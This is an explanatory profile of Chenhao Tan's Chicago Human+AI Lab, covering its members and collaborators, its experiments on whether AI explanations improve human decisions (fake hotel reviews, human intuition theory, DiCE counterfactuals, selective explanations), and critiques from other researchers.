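# Chenhao Tan's Chicago Human+AI Lab: People, Collaborations and Influence

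## The lab, its members and its collaborators

The Chicago Human+AI Lab is Chenhao Tan's research group at the University of Chicago. Tan is an associate professor in the computer science department and the Data Science Institute, according to the institute's *Chenhao Tan* page. The group studies how people work with AI systems, especially whether explaining an AI prediction helps the person who has to act on it. As of 2024, the lab described its goal as building "the best AI for humans". Only two of the four research areas it listed involved AI assistance. The other two were older interests of Tan's: language and social dynamics, and the growth of online communities.

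According to Tan's faculty profile at the University of Chicago, current methods of generating explanations fail to improve the decisions people make with AI because they leave out how people interpret what they see. The profile also says that the lab's methods, which try to model that interpretation, have substantially improved human performance.

The lab's acronym, CHAI, causes some confusion because the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a separate body at the University of California, Berkeley, uses it too.

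### A hotel review and the basic terms

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked paid online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews came from an existing collection about 20 Chicago hotels, with 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 made up by paid writers. People working alone do about as well as chance on this collection. A simple model got 87% right on reviews it had not seen in training.

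The model is simple enough to write down. It counts how often each word $i$ occurs in the review, $x_i$, multiplies each count by a learned weight $w_i$, and adds everything up:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The sign of the score decides the label, genuine or fake.

In AI-assisted decision making, a person sees a model's label, or some explanation of it, and then makes the final decision. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) call this "human-AI decision making" in their survey of experiments, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. It is most appealing in fields like criminal justice and medicine, where there are safety, ethical and legal reasons not to let a model decide alone.

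Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show people why a model made a prediction. One common kind of explanation, feature importance, marks the parts of the input that most affected the prediction. Lai and Tan highlighted the ten words in each review with the largest weights, regardless of sign, because showing the sign would have revealed the label. A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the input would have changed the prediction. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) use the usual example of a rejected loan applicant, who is told that an extra $10,000 of income would have been enough to get the loan.

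The weights highlighted in the hotel model come directly from that model. For a more complicated model, popular feature-importance methods fit a simpler model around the case at hand and explain the simpler one, so the explanation may misstate what the real model did. Mothilal and colleagues point out that a counterfactual avoids this problem because it reports an actual output of the model. A counterfactual can still be useless, for instance if it depends on the applicant changing something that nobody can change.

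Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design for them, adds a different test. Designers build and judge a human-centered explanation by what it does for the person who reads it. An explanation can be perfectly accurate about the model and still fail this test. Suppose an explanation highlights the word "Chicago" in a hotel review because the model treats it as a sign that the review is fake. Most readers would have no idea why, a puzzle that Lai, Han Liu and Tan used as the title of a 2020 paper. One possible reason is that someone who never stayed at the hotel names the city because they have nothing more specific to say; earlier research had found that fake reviews contain less spatial detail. But the highlight doesn't give that reason, so readers have to think of it themselves.

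The reader brings human intuition. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, a theoretical paper on when explanations can help, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) use this term for whatever a person knows or expects about the particular task. One of their examples is the expectation that older defendants are less likely to reoffend. They note that an intuition may be wrong.

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. This is a demanding standard. In the hotel example, a worker who always agrees with the model scores 87%. If the worker instead rejects a share $u$ of the model's correct labels and a share $c$ of its wrong ones, the worker's accuracy is $0.87(1-u) + 0.13c$. This exceeds 87% only if the worker is more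 than about 6.7 times as likely to reject a wrong label as a correct one.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that people cannot easily check unaided. The hotel task is arguably a small example of the problem, because people do so badly at it on their own.

### From Boulder to Chicago

Tan came to this subject from the study of persuasion. As a doctoral student at Cornell, he studied how wording affects what people do and believe online. A February 2021 University of Chicago profile, *New Asst. Prof. Chenhao Tan Explores The Future of Human-Centered AI*, describes a 2016 study of a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. People who wrote "we believe" were harder to persuade than people who wrote "I believe", and arguments worked better when they followed the style of the original post. The two subjects are related because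 an explanation of an AI prediction is also a message that somebody has to interpret.

After Cornell, Tan spent a year as a postdoc at the University of Washington and three years as an assistant professor at the University of Colorado Boulder. He joined Chicago in January 2021. In the profile from that winter, he hoped for AI that would advise people on matters such as bail or medical treatment, rather than systems in which a person merely confirms a yes-or-no answer.

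The date of the move matters for credit. dblp's *Chenhao Tan*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, shows how much was already in print by then:

- the first hotel-review experiment (November 2018)
- a paper with Brian Lubars on which tasks people want to hand to AI (February 2019)
- the counterfactual paper with Mothilal and Sharma (May 2019 as a preprint, January 2020 at a conference)
- the "Chicago" paper (January 2020)

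Tan was at Boulder when he worked on all of these. Not everyone in the group moved to Chicago with him. Vivian Lai still listed Boulder as an affiliation on a 2023 paper whose coauthors included three people at Chicago. "The Chicago lab" is therefore a loose name, because the group had people in both places for some years.

### Students and postdocs

After Tan, Lai is the central figure in the work on human decisions. Lai was first author of at least seven papers with him between 2018 and 2023, including the hotel-review experiment, the survey and two later papers on new forms of assistance. As of June 2026, Lai's page lists a PhD from Boulder, time at Visa Research and a current job as senior applied scientist at Microsoft.

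Han Liu worked with Lai and Tan on the "Chicago" paper and then led a 2021 study of interactive explanations and of cases unlike the model's training data. Liu was also first author of a 2023 paper on a different kind of help, showing people similar past cases. It aimed to make the model's measure of similarity match human judgment. Liu has since finished a PhD at Chicago, but Liu's current position is unconfirmed.

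Chacha Chen and Shi Feng contributed equally to the 2022 paper on human intuition. Chen later worked on medical imaging, including a study in which radiologists gave too little weight to AI advice when diagnosing prostate cancer. According to Chen's page in May 2026, Chen had graduated from the lab and was on the technical staff of Microsoft AI. The 2022 paper lists Feng under Chicago's computer science department. He is generally counted among the lab's postdocs, though the available profiles do not confirm the title. As of July 2026, he was an assistant professor at George Washington University working on human oversight of AI systems, according to the university's *Shi Feng* page.

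Samuel Carton was a postdoc with Tan, first at Boulder and then at Chicago, after a PhD at the University of Michigan, according to the speaker biography in the University of Minnesota's *CS&E Colloquium* notice. Much of his work concerns rationales, the passages that people mark as their reasons for labelling a text a certain way. In the Minnesota talk, he argued that explanations should run in both directions, so that a person can use the model's explanation to check a prediction and the model can learn from the person's explanation to become more accurate or harder to fool. Carton was an assistant professor at the University of New Hampshire as of July 2026.

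Carton's second direction connects to the lab's work on language. Yangqiaoyu (Rosa) Zhou studied whether models learn better from a few examples when they also get explanations in ordinary sentences. Zhou then worked on hypothesis generation, in which a language model looks at data and proposes a readable statement of the pattern behind it. A Microsoft profile from August 2026 lists Zhou as a senior applied scientist on Teams who recently graduated from the lab. Haokun Liu (not known to be related to Han Liu) worked with Zhou on the first hypothesis paper in 2024 and was first author of the next, which drew on published literature as well as data. Liu was a fourth-year PhD student in the lab in June 2025, but no later source confirms Liu's current position.

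Chao-Chun Hsu, who spent a year at Boulder before transferring to Chicago, is one of the few people known to have moved with the group. Hsu's papers with Tan use doctors' notes to study medical decisions, including one on signs of physician fatigue. The University of Chicago page that lists Hsu as a student is undated and may well be old.

Among current students, Xiaoyan Bai has studied why language models fail to learn multiplication and whether they can recognise their own writing. A University of Chicago page listed Bai as a PhD student and lab member as of July 2026. In August, another of the university's pages listed Qirun Dai, who studies reasoning in language models, as a first-year student. Dang Nguyen, a first-year PhD student in March 2026, has worked on AI-written radiology reports and on racial bias in models' decisions. None of the three works mainly on the kind of experiment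 the lab became known for.

### Vera Liao and Amit Sharma

Two outside researchers have repeatedly co-authored papers with the lab, and each brought a distinct body of earlier work. Author lists don't show who had which idea, but that earlier work makes it fairly easy to see what each could have contributed.

Q. Vera Liao had a background in HCI and, as a researcher at IBM, had approached XAI from the perspective of people who design products. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners and compiled a bank of questions that users might ask an AI system. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) built on this idea with a method in which designers find out what users want to ask, then pick the XAI technique that answers it. In the hotel case, a designer might answer "why did you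 call this one fake?" with highlighted words and "what would have made it look genuine?" with a counterfactual. Tan's experiments up to then had mostly started with an existing explanation and tested whether it raised people's accuracy.

The joint papers begin with the survey in December 2021, after Liao had moved to Microsoft Research. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) followed with a study of content moderation, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. That same year, Liao, Tan, Carton and Feng taught a tutorial, *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, with three others, including the psychologist Tania Lombrozo.

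*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches most clearly. It draws on the idea from social science that people who explain something rarely list every cause, but choose the ones they think will matter to the listener. XAI methods mostly skip this step. The researchers collected people's judgements about which words were relevant in a small sample of texts, trained a second model to predict such judgements for new texts, and used its predictions to decide which of the first model's highlighted words to emphasise. This changes only how the first model's reasons are presented, not its prediction.

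dblp has no joint paper after 2023 in a list last updated in February 2026. Liao is now an associate professor at Michigan, as the University of Michigan's *Q. Vera Liao* page showed in July 2026. Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2024) still had her at Microsoft Research Montréal in January 2024.

Amit Sharma is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India and, like Tan, has a Cornell doctorate in computer science. Sharma studies causal inference, which tries to separate what an action brought about from what would have happened anyway. On a Microsoft profile from September 2026, Sharma reports that shopping recommendations such as Amazon's cause under 10% of traffic. People credit recommendation systems with roughly 30 to 80% of activity on a site.

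Tan has collaborated with Sharma for longer than with Liao. Their work together started with the 2019 preprint of the counterfactual paper, which introduced a method now known as DiCE. Ramaravind Mothilal, the first author, was also at Microsoft Research India, which therefore deserves at least as much credit as Boulder. The paper already considered causality. A program that alters each fact about a person separately may advise an applicant to get a higher degree and also become younger, and the researchers proposed filtering out such impossible suggestions. Sharma also co-wrote the 2022 paper on human intuition, which uses adapted causal diagrams to analyze explanations.

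The most recent joint paper in dblp's list moves from explaining models to testing how well language models reason about causes. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) wrote short programs containing a hidden number and asked what a program would have returned for a different input if the hidden number had stayed the same. One program draws $r$ at random from 2 to 8. If the input $x$ is 15 or less, it returns $r - x$. For larger inputs, it returns $x + r$ if $r$ is below 5 and $r \times x$ otherwise. If an input of 10 returned −4, then $r$ must have been 6, so an input of 20 would have returned 120.

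Working backwards to $r = 6$, which the researchers call abduction, is the key step. If the question states the hidden number, a model only has to run the program again, and they argue that many earlier tests of "counterfactual" reasoning were of this easier sort. Strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet, lost 25–40% in accuracy when they had to work the number out. Training smaller models to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions improved their performance on familiar kinds of program but worsened it on unfamiliar ones. The gains from reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, carried over to new kinds of program and even to math word problems. Aniket Vashishtha of the University of Illinois shares first authorship with Dai, and Tan jointly advised the work with Sharma and Hao Peng, also of Illinois.

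## Why AI explanations often fail to improve human decisions

The lab's main claim is that an explanation can improve a decision only when it combines with what the reader already knows or expects about the task. Tan's group reached this view through an experiment with disappointing results, a theory of why such results occur, and two attempts to improve on them. The studies date from 2018 to 2023 and used simple or small models, such as linear models based on word counts and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. None of them tested a chatbot that explains its answers in sentences, so the percentages below are findings about earlier models.

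### Labels helped more than explanations

In the hotel-review experiment, Lai and Tan gave groups of 80 workers different amounts of help. After three practice reviews, each person judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. One group saw only the review. Three groups each saw a different explanation without the model's label: the ten highest-weighted words in a single colour, the same words shaded by weight, or two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake. Other groups saw the label, alone or with other information.

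| What the worker saw | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Explanation only | slightly higher |
| Label only | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Model alone) | 87% |

Explanations alone barely helped. The gain was statistically significant for the two kinds of highlighting but not for the similar reviews. The researchers suspected that much of the gain came from the practice reviews. One was a fake with many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

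Adding shaded words to the label raised accuracy by more than ten points, which looks like a success for explanation. But these workers followed the model's label 78.7% of the time. Someone who followed it that often at random, with no idea which labels were wrong, would score

$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 \approx 71\%$$

So the workers' accuracy depended almost entirely on how often they followed the model, rather than on knowing when to follow it. Highlighting random words made people follow the model's label more often than showing the label alone did. Falsely telling them that the model was only 50% accurate had the same effect, unless Lai and Tan explained that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

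Nobody had taught the workers to read the highlights, so *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) added a tutorial. After the tutorial, workers were only about 60% accurate when they judged reviews unaided, and about 70% accurate when they saw highlights coloured to show which label each word favoured. The models were more than 85% accurate. Highlights from a linear model helped people more than highlights from BERT, even though BERT was more accurate.

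Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, studied other tasks, predicting reoffending and guessing professions from short biographies. They let people edit a case and watch the prediction change, and they included unfamiliar cases, such as defendants younger than any in the training data. Interactivity made the AI seem more useful in the reoffending tasks but did not make people more accurate, and it may have led them to dwell on age and race. On the unfamiliar cases, where the model did worse, assisted people came closer to its accuracy and occasionally slightly beat it.

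### Three things a person might understand

Chen and colleagues looked for a general reason behind mixed results like these. Their theory starts from three functions of an input $X$, here a hotel review:

- **Task decision boundary**, $f$: the rule that gives each input its true label. For a hotel review, the true label depends on whether the writer really stayed there.
- **Model decision boundary**, $g$: the rule that gives each input the model's label.
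- **Model error**, $z$: an indicator that equals 1 where the two labels differ and 0 where they agree, or $z(X) = \mathbb{I}[f(X) \neq g(X)]$.

The word "boundary" comes from picturing the reviews as dots on a sheet of paper. One line separates the genuine reviews from the fake ones, another shows where the model separates them, and the area between the two lines is the model's error.

A person has an approximate version of each function in mind. An experimenter can test these by asking whether a review is fake, what the model will predict, or whether the model is wrong. The researchers reviewed 32 earlier experiments and fit every quantitative measure of "understanding" into this scheme. The distinction is useful because someone can become very good at predicting the model while learning nothing about which reviews are fake.

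The theory mainly concerns what the lab calls discovery tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting reoffending, in which people do not already know the answer. In emulation tasks, such as sorting articles by topic, people supply the correct labels and the model imitates them, so an explanation cannot improve their answer on a single article. It can still help a developer who knows the right answer find out why the model got it wrong.

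### The argument applied to a hotel review

Chen and colleagues imagine the review being judged by an alien with no intuition about the task. The alien understands no human language, so each word is just a string of bits to it.

1. The explanation comes from the model alone. This is true of the highlighted words in the hotel study, and also of counterfactuals and the popular methods for more complicated models, which use nothing but the model and the input.
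2. If the interface hides the label, highlights can help the alien guess it. The alien may learn that the model associates the string for "Chicago" with fake reviews. This is a better understanding of $g$, and it is the paper's first theorem.
3. If the interface shows the label, the alien no longer has to guess what the model predicts for this review. What remains is whether the prediction is wrong. With only two possible labels, knowing that is the same as knowing the true one.
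4. The highlights cannot settle this. For a given model and review, the explanation $E$ is statistically independent of the true label $Y$, so it adds no evidence about the truth.
5. Nor can the highlights hold a clue that the model failed to use, because the theory assumes that the label is already the best prediction the model can make. The alien should therefore accept every label and score 87%. This is the second theorem.

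So the alien and the model together cannot do better than the model alone. Complementary performance in a discovery task requires some assumption about human intuition.

A person in the alien's place may think that the name of the city should not affect the answer, which is an intuition about *relevance*. Or the person may accept that the word matters but expect it to count in the other direction, which is an intuition about *mechanism*. Either way, the highlight gives the person a reason from outside the model to doubt the label. If such doubts are concentrated enough on the model's mistakes, the person can beat 87%.

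Intuition makes improvement possible, but it can easily be mistaken, and then it makes decisions worse. Chen and colleagues use the word "Chicago" as an example both of a word that people recognise as irrelevant and of a real pattern that people do not yet know about. In this collection of reviews, it is a useful clue. The researchers suggest telling readers how accurate the model is when it relies on the word, with 90% as an invented figure. If that figure were right, a worker who overruled every such label would be wrong nine times out of ten.

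The other way an explanation can help is by teaching the reader something new. A reader might work out why people who invent a hotel stay tend to mention the city's name, and then apply that idea to later reviews. The tutorials were meant to encourage this kind of learning and had modest success. In a small preliminary study, all 12 people who saw example reviews were confused about why the model had highlighted particular words.

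### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The theorem depends on the assumption that the explanation comes only from the model. It would not cover an interface that also reported the model's error rate on similar reviews, because that rate is outside information about $f$. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information.

The theorem depends just as much on the assumption that the label is the model's best prediction. If a model's internal workings contained useful evidence that its final label didn't reflect, an explanation could reveal it. Confidence scores complicate the theorem because a score comes from the model alone, yet it can help people choose which labels to check, even if accepting the label remains the best bet on every review. The theorem is therefore more convincing about final answers than about where to spend time checking.

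The theory also assumes an ideal reader who uses all available information rationally and faces one case at a time. It sets an upper limit on what explanations can do but does not predict how real people will behave, so the theorem is compatible with the ten-point gain from shaded words. Workers who saw only the label were far below 87% because they often ignored good advice, and the highlights led them to ignore it less. An explanation can thus bring people closer to the model's accuracy without enabling them to exceed it.

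Under these assumptions, the result is close to true by definition, because the answer cannot improve if neither the explanation nor the reader adds anything to the label. Even a perfectly faithful explanation has this limit when the reader lacks relevant intuitions, so the result rules out the common hope that describing the model more faithfully would be enough to help people make better decisions.

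### An experiment on income

Chen and colleagues tested whether intuition affects how people respond to explanations by asking 242 online participants to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles listing only age and education. A made-up AI gave a prediction and highlighted one of the two features as more important. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B" so that they couldn't draw on intuitions about age and education.

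Participants who saw the anonymous features agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who could read the profiles. Part of this gap comes from the study's design. Half of the predictions contradicted the common view that education matters more than age, which gave participants who could read the profiles a reason to disagree.

A better test used the 70 participants who held that view and also expected income to rise with both age and education. The researchers showed them predictions that matched these expectations, such as that a 24-year-old with a master's degree earns more than $50,000. Participants agreed with the AI 90.71% of the time when it highlighted education and 83.57% when it highlighted age. The difference is only ten answers out of 140, but it is statistically significant. Since the predictions were the same, it must come from the explanation.

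So people do check explanations against what they expect. The experiment doesn't show whether this improves their decisions, because it measured agreement, not accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't directly validate the theorems. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) adopts the same account of intuition, but found no earlier experiments on which kinds of intuition people use.

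### Past cases that look similar to people

One way to act on the diagnosis is to build human judgment into the model. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, using systems that explain by showing similar past cases. An image model represents each picture as a list of numbers and treats two pictures as similar when their numbers are close. If the model has learned only to get labels right, it may treat pictures as similar that look quite different to a person.

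The researchers showed online workers a reference picture and two candidates and asked which candidate looked more like the reference. They collected 4,000 of these judgments for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays. They then trained a single model on labels and judgments together, by minimising the combined loss

$$\lambda\left[-\sum_{(x,y)\sim D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+(1-\lambda)\left[\sum_{(x^r,x^+,x^-)\sim T}\max\big(d_\theta(x^r,x^+)-d_\theta(x^r,x^-)+1,\;0\big)\right]$$

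The term multiplied by $\lambda$ is the usual classification loss on the labelled data $D$, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct label $y$ of picture $x$. The other term uses the human judgments $T$, where $x^r$ is the reference, $x^+$ is the candidate the worker chose, $x^-$ is the one the worker rejected, and $d_\theta$ is the distance between two pictures' lists of numbers. A judgment adds no penalty once the chosen picture is at least one unit closer to the reference than the rejected one. The model is an ordinary classifier when $\lambda = 1$ and learns only similarity when $\lambda = 0$; the main experiments used 0.5.

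Training a separate similarity model to pick the examples would have been easier, but those examples would have had no connection to how the classifier reached its label. The researchers regard using such examples as persuasion rather than justification.

In the main test, participants saw a picture with the nearest example from each class and no AI prediction. They could simply choose the class whose example looked more like the picture. Their accuracy depended heavily on which model had picked the examples:

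| Source of the examples | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random choice within each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Model with combined loss | 95.3% | 79.1% |

People classifying butterflies and moths did worse with the ordinary classifier's examples than with random ones, even though the classifier was 97.5% accurate. This is probably the lab's clearest demonstration that an accurate model can still be bad at helping people make decisions.

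A simulation with an artificial "human" suggests that the benefit of the human judgments came from more than extra information about the labels. Comparisons generated from the labels alone led to 72.3% accuracy, below the ordinary classifier's 89.7%. Comparisons between two candidates of the same class, which cannot reveal the label, led to 96.0%.

One result fits less well. When Liu and colleagues asked people directly which model's example looked closer to the picture, they chose the combined model's only 53.2% of the time for butterflies and moths and 51.6% for X-rays. The X-ray result was not significantly different from chance. This comparison covered only examples from the picture's own class, so better examples from the opposite class may explain much of the gain in accuracy, though the experiment doesn't settle this.

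The participants also had no medical training, and they still scored only 79.1%, far below the X-ray classifier's 97.3%. Since they never saw its predictions, the study could not measure over-reliance or test whether people working with the model do better than the model alone. The underlying network, ResNet-18, is a small image model from the mid-2010s.

### Showing only part of an explanation

Selective explanations address the same problem without changing the model. Lai and colleagues asked participants to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They trained BERT on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it reached 85.2% accuracy. LIME, a standard feature-importance method, chose ten words to highlight. A second model, trained on people's judgments, marked some of these as irrelevant, and the interface greyed them out. Deleting them would have looked cleaner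 but would have hidden part of what influenced the prediction.

In the first of two experiments, with 118 participants, some people freely listed the important words in ten reviews, while others marked whether they agreed with the AI's highlights. They then judged 20 new reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. They were not significantly more accurate or less over-reliant on the AI than a group that saw ordinary highlights, though they found the AI more useful and the task more demanding. Free listing also produced little material, about 11 words per person, compared with 52 for those who responded to the AI's highlights.

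Everyone in that experiment saw the same 20 reviews, and two of them caused a large share of the mistakes. The second experiment, with 161 new participants, therefore gave some groups randomly drawn reviews. It also replaced personal input with the pooled judgments of people who had critiqued the highlights earlier. On the random reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and cut over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. On the original 20 reviews, selective explanations again had no significant benefit, and the trend was slightly negative.

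Because the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews, these figures imply that the rate at which people accepted its correct predictions went from about 94% to 95%. People rejected more wrong labels without rejecting more right ones, a discernment that participants in the hotel study almost entirely lacked.

On reviews that the AI got wrong, greying out words raised the share of remaining highlights that pointed to the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%, which may explain the effect. Lai and colleagues link this to the theory of intuition, because a greyed-out word marks a place where the model relied on something that people would not.

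The improvement on random reviews is encouraging, but it does not show complementary performance. The researchers deliberately raised the AI's error rate to one half, and no group judged the reviews without AI, so it is unclear whether the assisted participants did better than they would have alone. The method also needs people who know the task. Most readers can tell that "this" does not indicate whether a film review is positive, but with hotel reviews they might well grey out "Chicago", which is one of the model's better clues.

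## How the work was taken up, and where other researchers disagree

The lab's influence is easiest to document for DiCE, the counterfactual method that Mothilal and Sharma developed with Tan, because other people can run it on their own models. But they can use DiCE without accepting the lab's view of human intuition. Mothilal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, without human participants.

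### DiCE and the rejected loan applicant

One counterfactual may be no help to the person who receives it. An applicant who can't earn another $10,000 might still be able to borrow less. DiCE therefore looks for a set of $k$ altered applications, $c_1,\dots,c_k$, that would all have succeeded but that differ from one another. It does this by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K)$$

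where $x$ is the original application, $f$ is the lender's model and $y$ is the outcome the applicant wants. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much closeness and variety matter. The first two terms extend an earlier proposal by Wachter and colleagues for finding a single counterfactual.

The yloss term penalises an altered application that the model still rejects. The penalty disappears once the model's probability of approval passes about 73%. A penalty based on the distance from 100% would continue to favour bigger changes even after the application had changed enough to be approved.

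The dist term keeps the changes small. For a number such as income, DiCE divides the change by a measure of how much incomes vary in the training data. For a category, any change counts as 1, so getting a new degree counts the same as changing any other category, however many years it takes. Users can correct for this by giving features their own weights, limiting their range or ruling out changes to them.

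The last term rewards variety. $K$ is a table of similarities, in which the entry for two counterfactuals is $1/(1+\text{dist})$. For just two of them, at distance $d$ from each other,

$$\det K=\det\begin{pmatrix}1&\frac{1}{1+d}\\[2pt]\frac{1}{1+d}&1\end{pmatrix}=1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

Two identical suggestions score 0. The score is 0.56 at $d=0.5$ and 0.94 at $d=3$, and never exceeds 1. Separating near-duplicates therefore raises DiCE's score a lot, while pushing apart suggestions that already differ raises it very little.

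Mothilal and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on the counterfactuals alone and used it in place of human participants, to stand in for a rational person extrapolating from the examples. The classifier imitated the original model's decisions on nearby inputs about as well as LIME did. Some counterfactuals changed a person's race or gender, which an applicant can't act on but which can help someone check the model for bias. The idea that varied counterfactuals help real applicants remained a hypothesis.

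The researchers released DiCE as open-source software through Microsoft's GitHub account, and Microsoft later used it for the counterfactual part of its Responsible AI dashboard, a tool developers use to examine their models. Other researchers also use DiCE as a test case. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) uses it as an example of methods that search a trained model, and contrasts it with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach, which starts from an account of what causes what in the world. The difference matters to borrowers, because extra income might get them approved by the lender's model without making them more likely to repay.

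### A survey that others could reuse

For their survey of human-AI decision experiments, Lai and colleagues went through the 2018–2021 proceedings of leading conferences on HCI, fairness and language technology, and followed up references. From more than 130 papers, they kept those that tested how people make decisions with AI and left out work aimed at improving the model. They give the final count as over 80 in the method section but over 100 in the abstract.

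| What they classified | Main groups | Gaps they found |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | Field; risk; expertise needed; subjectivity; emulation or discovery | Available datasets drive the choice, so there are many studies of reoffending and few of hiring |
| AI assistance | The prediction; information about the prediction; information about the model and its data; workflow and user control | Most studies test one or a few kinds of help, on isolated decisions |
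| Measures | For the decision: accuracy, speed, satisfaction. For the AI: understanding, trust and reliance, fairness, usability | Researchers write their own questionnaires, often don't publish them, and sometimes treat reliance as if it were trust |

More papers used simple models than deep learning, and in 11 the researchers used no model and made up the AI's output by hand. Experts seldom took part, even when the task called for them. The lab's own early experiments fit this description fairly well. Lai and colleagues recommended that researchers justify their choice of task, start from what decision makers need rather than from the available explanation techniques, follow people over longer periods, and share materials so that others can replicate the work.

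Critics of the field have made the most substantial documented use of the survey. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) drew 46 studies from it and checked whether those studies supported their conclusions. By contrast, *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the lab, cites the survey as background, for instance to show that interest in the subject is growing.

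It also can't distinguish agreement with the lab from use of its data. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) cites the hotel-review experiment as one of several in which people with AI did not outperform the AI alone. The citation is a fair use of the result, but it doesn't imply agreement with Tan's explanation.

### Other origins of the human-centered approach

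Several people, either before the lab or at about the same time, had the idea that explanations should suit their readers. Tim Miller, an Australian computer scientist (not the Miller who worked on Liao's interview study), reviewed research from philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2017. Miller argued that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and described how people explain things selectively, which the lab's selective explanations imitate.

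Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech set out a research program called "human-centered explainable AI" in 2020. They put more weight than Tan's group did on the social setting in which someone uses a system, such as a workplace. Liao, whose question bank for designers also dates from 2020, later worked with them on interfaces that show how colleagues responded to an AI's earlier advice.

Most of the papers in the survey come from outside the lab, which is good evidence against giving one group the credit. The lab's more distinctive contribution was to state formally what a reader must add before an explanation can improve a decision.

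### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give another reason for the disappointing results. They argue that an explanation enables complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI's answer is that a maze can be solved. Someone who sees only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it quickly and reject it if it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't allow this kind of check, because a reader can't tell from the word "Chicago" whether the writer stayed at the hotel.

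Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. People given AI explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone in only eight of them, and in three of those eight, so did people who saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The other five were the only ones of the 29 in which the explanation let people check the AI's answer. Three of the lab's experiments are among the 21 failures, and one of the five clear successes is a trivia study that Shi Feng co-wrote before joining Tan's group. The pattern is striking, but five successes are not many, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were checkable, presumably knowing how each experiment had turned out.

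Fok and Weld's argument partly overlaps with the lab's. Tracing a path through a maze helps only someone who knows that paths can't cross walls, and the lab would call that knowledge an intuition about the task. Both groups also doubt that describing a model more faithfully is enough. But the lab's theory is about information. Its ideal reader has unlimited time to think, could solve any maze unaided, and would gain nothing from seeing the path. Fok and Weld are concerned with effort, and seeing the path saves a real person a great deal of it.

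The practical disagreement is over tasks where nobody can check the answer. Fok and Weld think most tasks are like this and no type of explanation will help much on them. The lab hopes readers can still use their fallible hunches to catch some of the model's mistakes. Its film-review experiment with greyed-out words is modest evidence for this. But people can judge a film review fairly well just by reading it, so the result may not carry over to fake hotel reviews or medical scans.

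### Did people really decide badly?

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one, including the payoffs and how the AI's advice relates to the truth. A bad outcome alone doesn't show that a decision was flawed, just as taking an umbrella when rain is likely isn't a mistake if the day stays dry.

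One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is delayed. Declining loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is delayed. If $p$ is the probability of a delay, booking is the better choice when

$$0.5(1-p)-p>-0.5(1-p)+0.8p,\quad\text{that is, when } p<0.36$$

Suppose that an AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and that it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance of a delay is 80% and the participant should not book the flight. If only one flight in ten is delayed, the chance is 31%, and the participant should book despite the AI's prediction. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't tell which choice is right, so the experimenter has no grounds for calling either one over-reliance or under-reliance.

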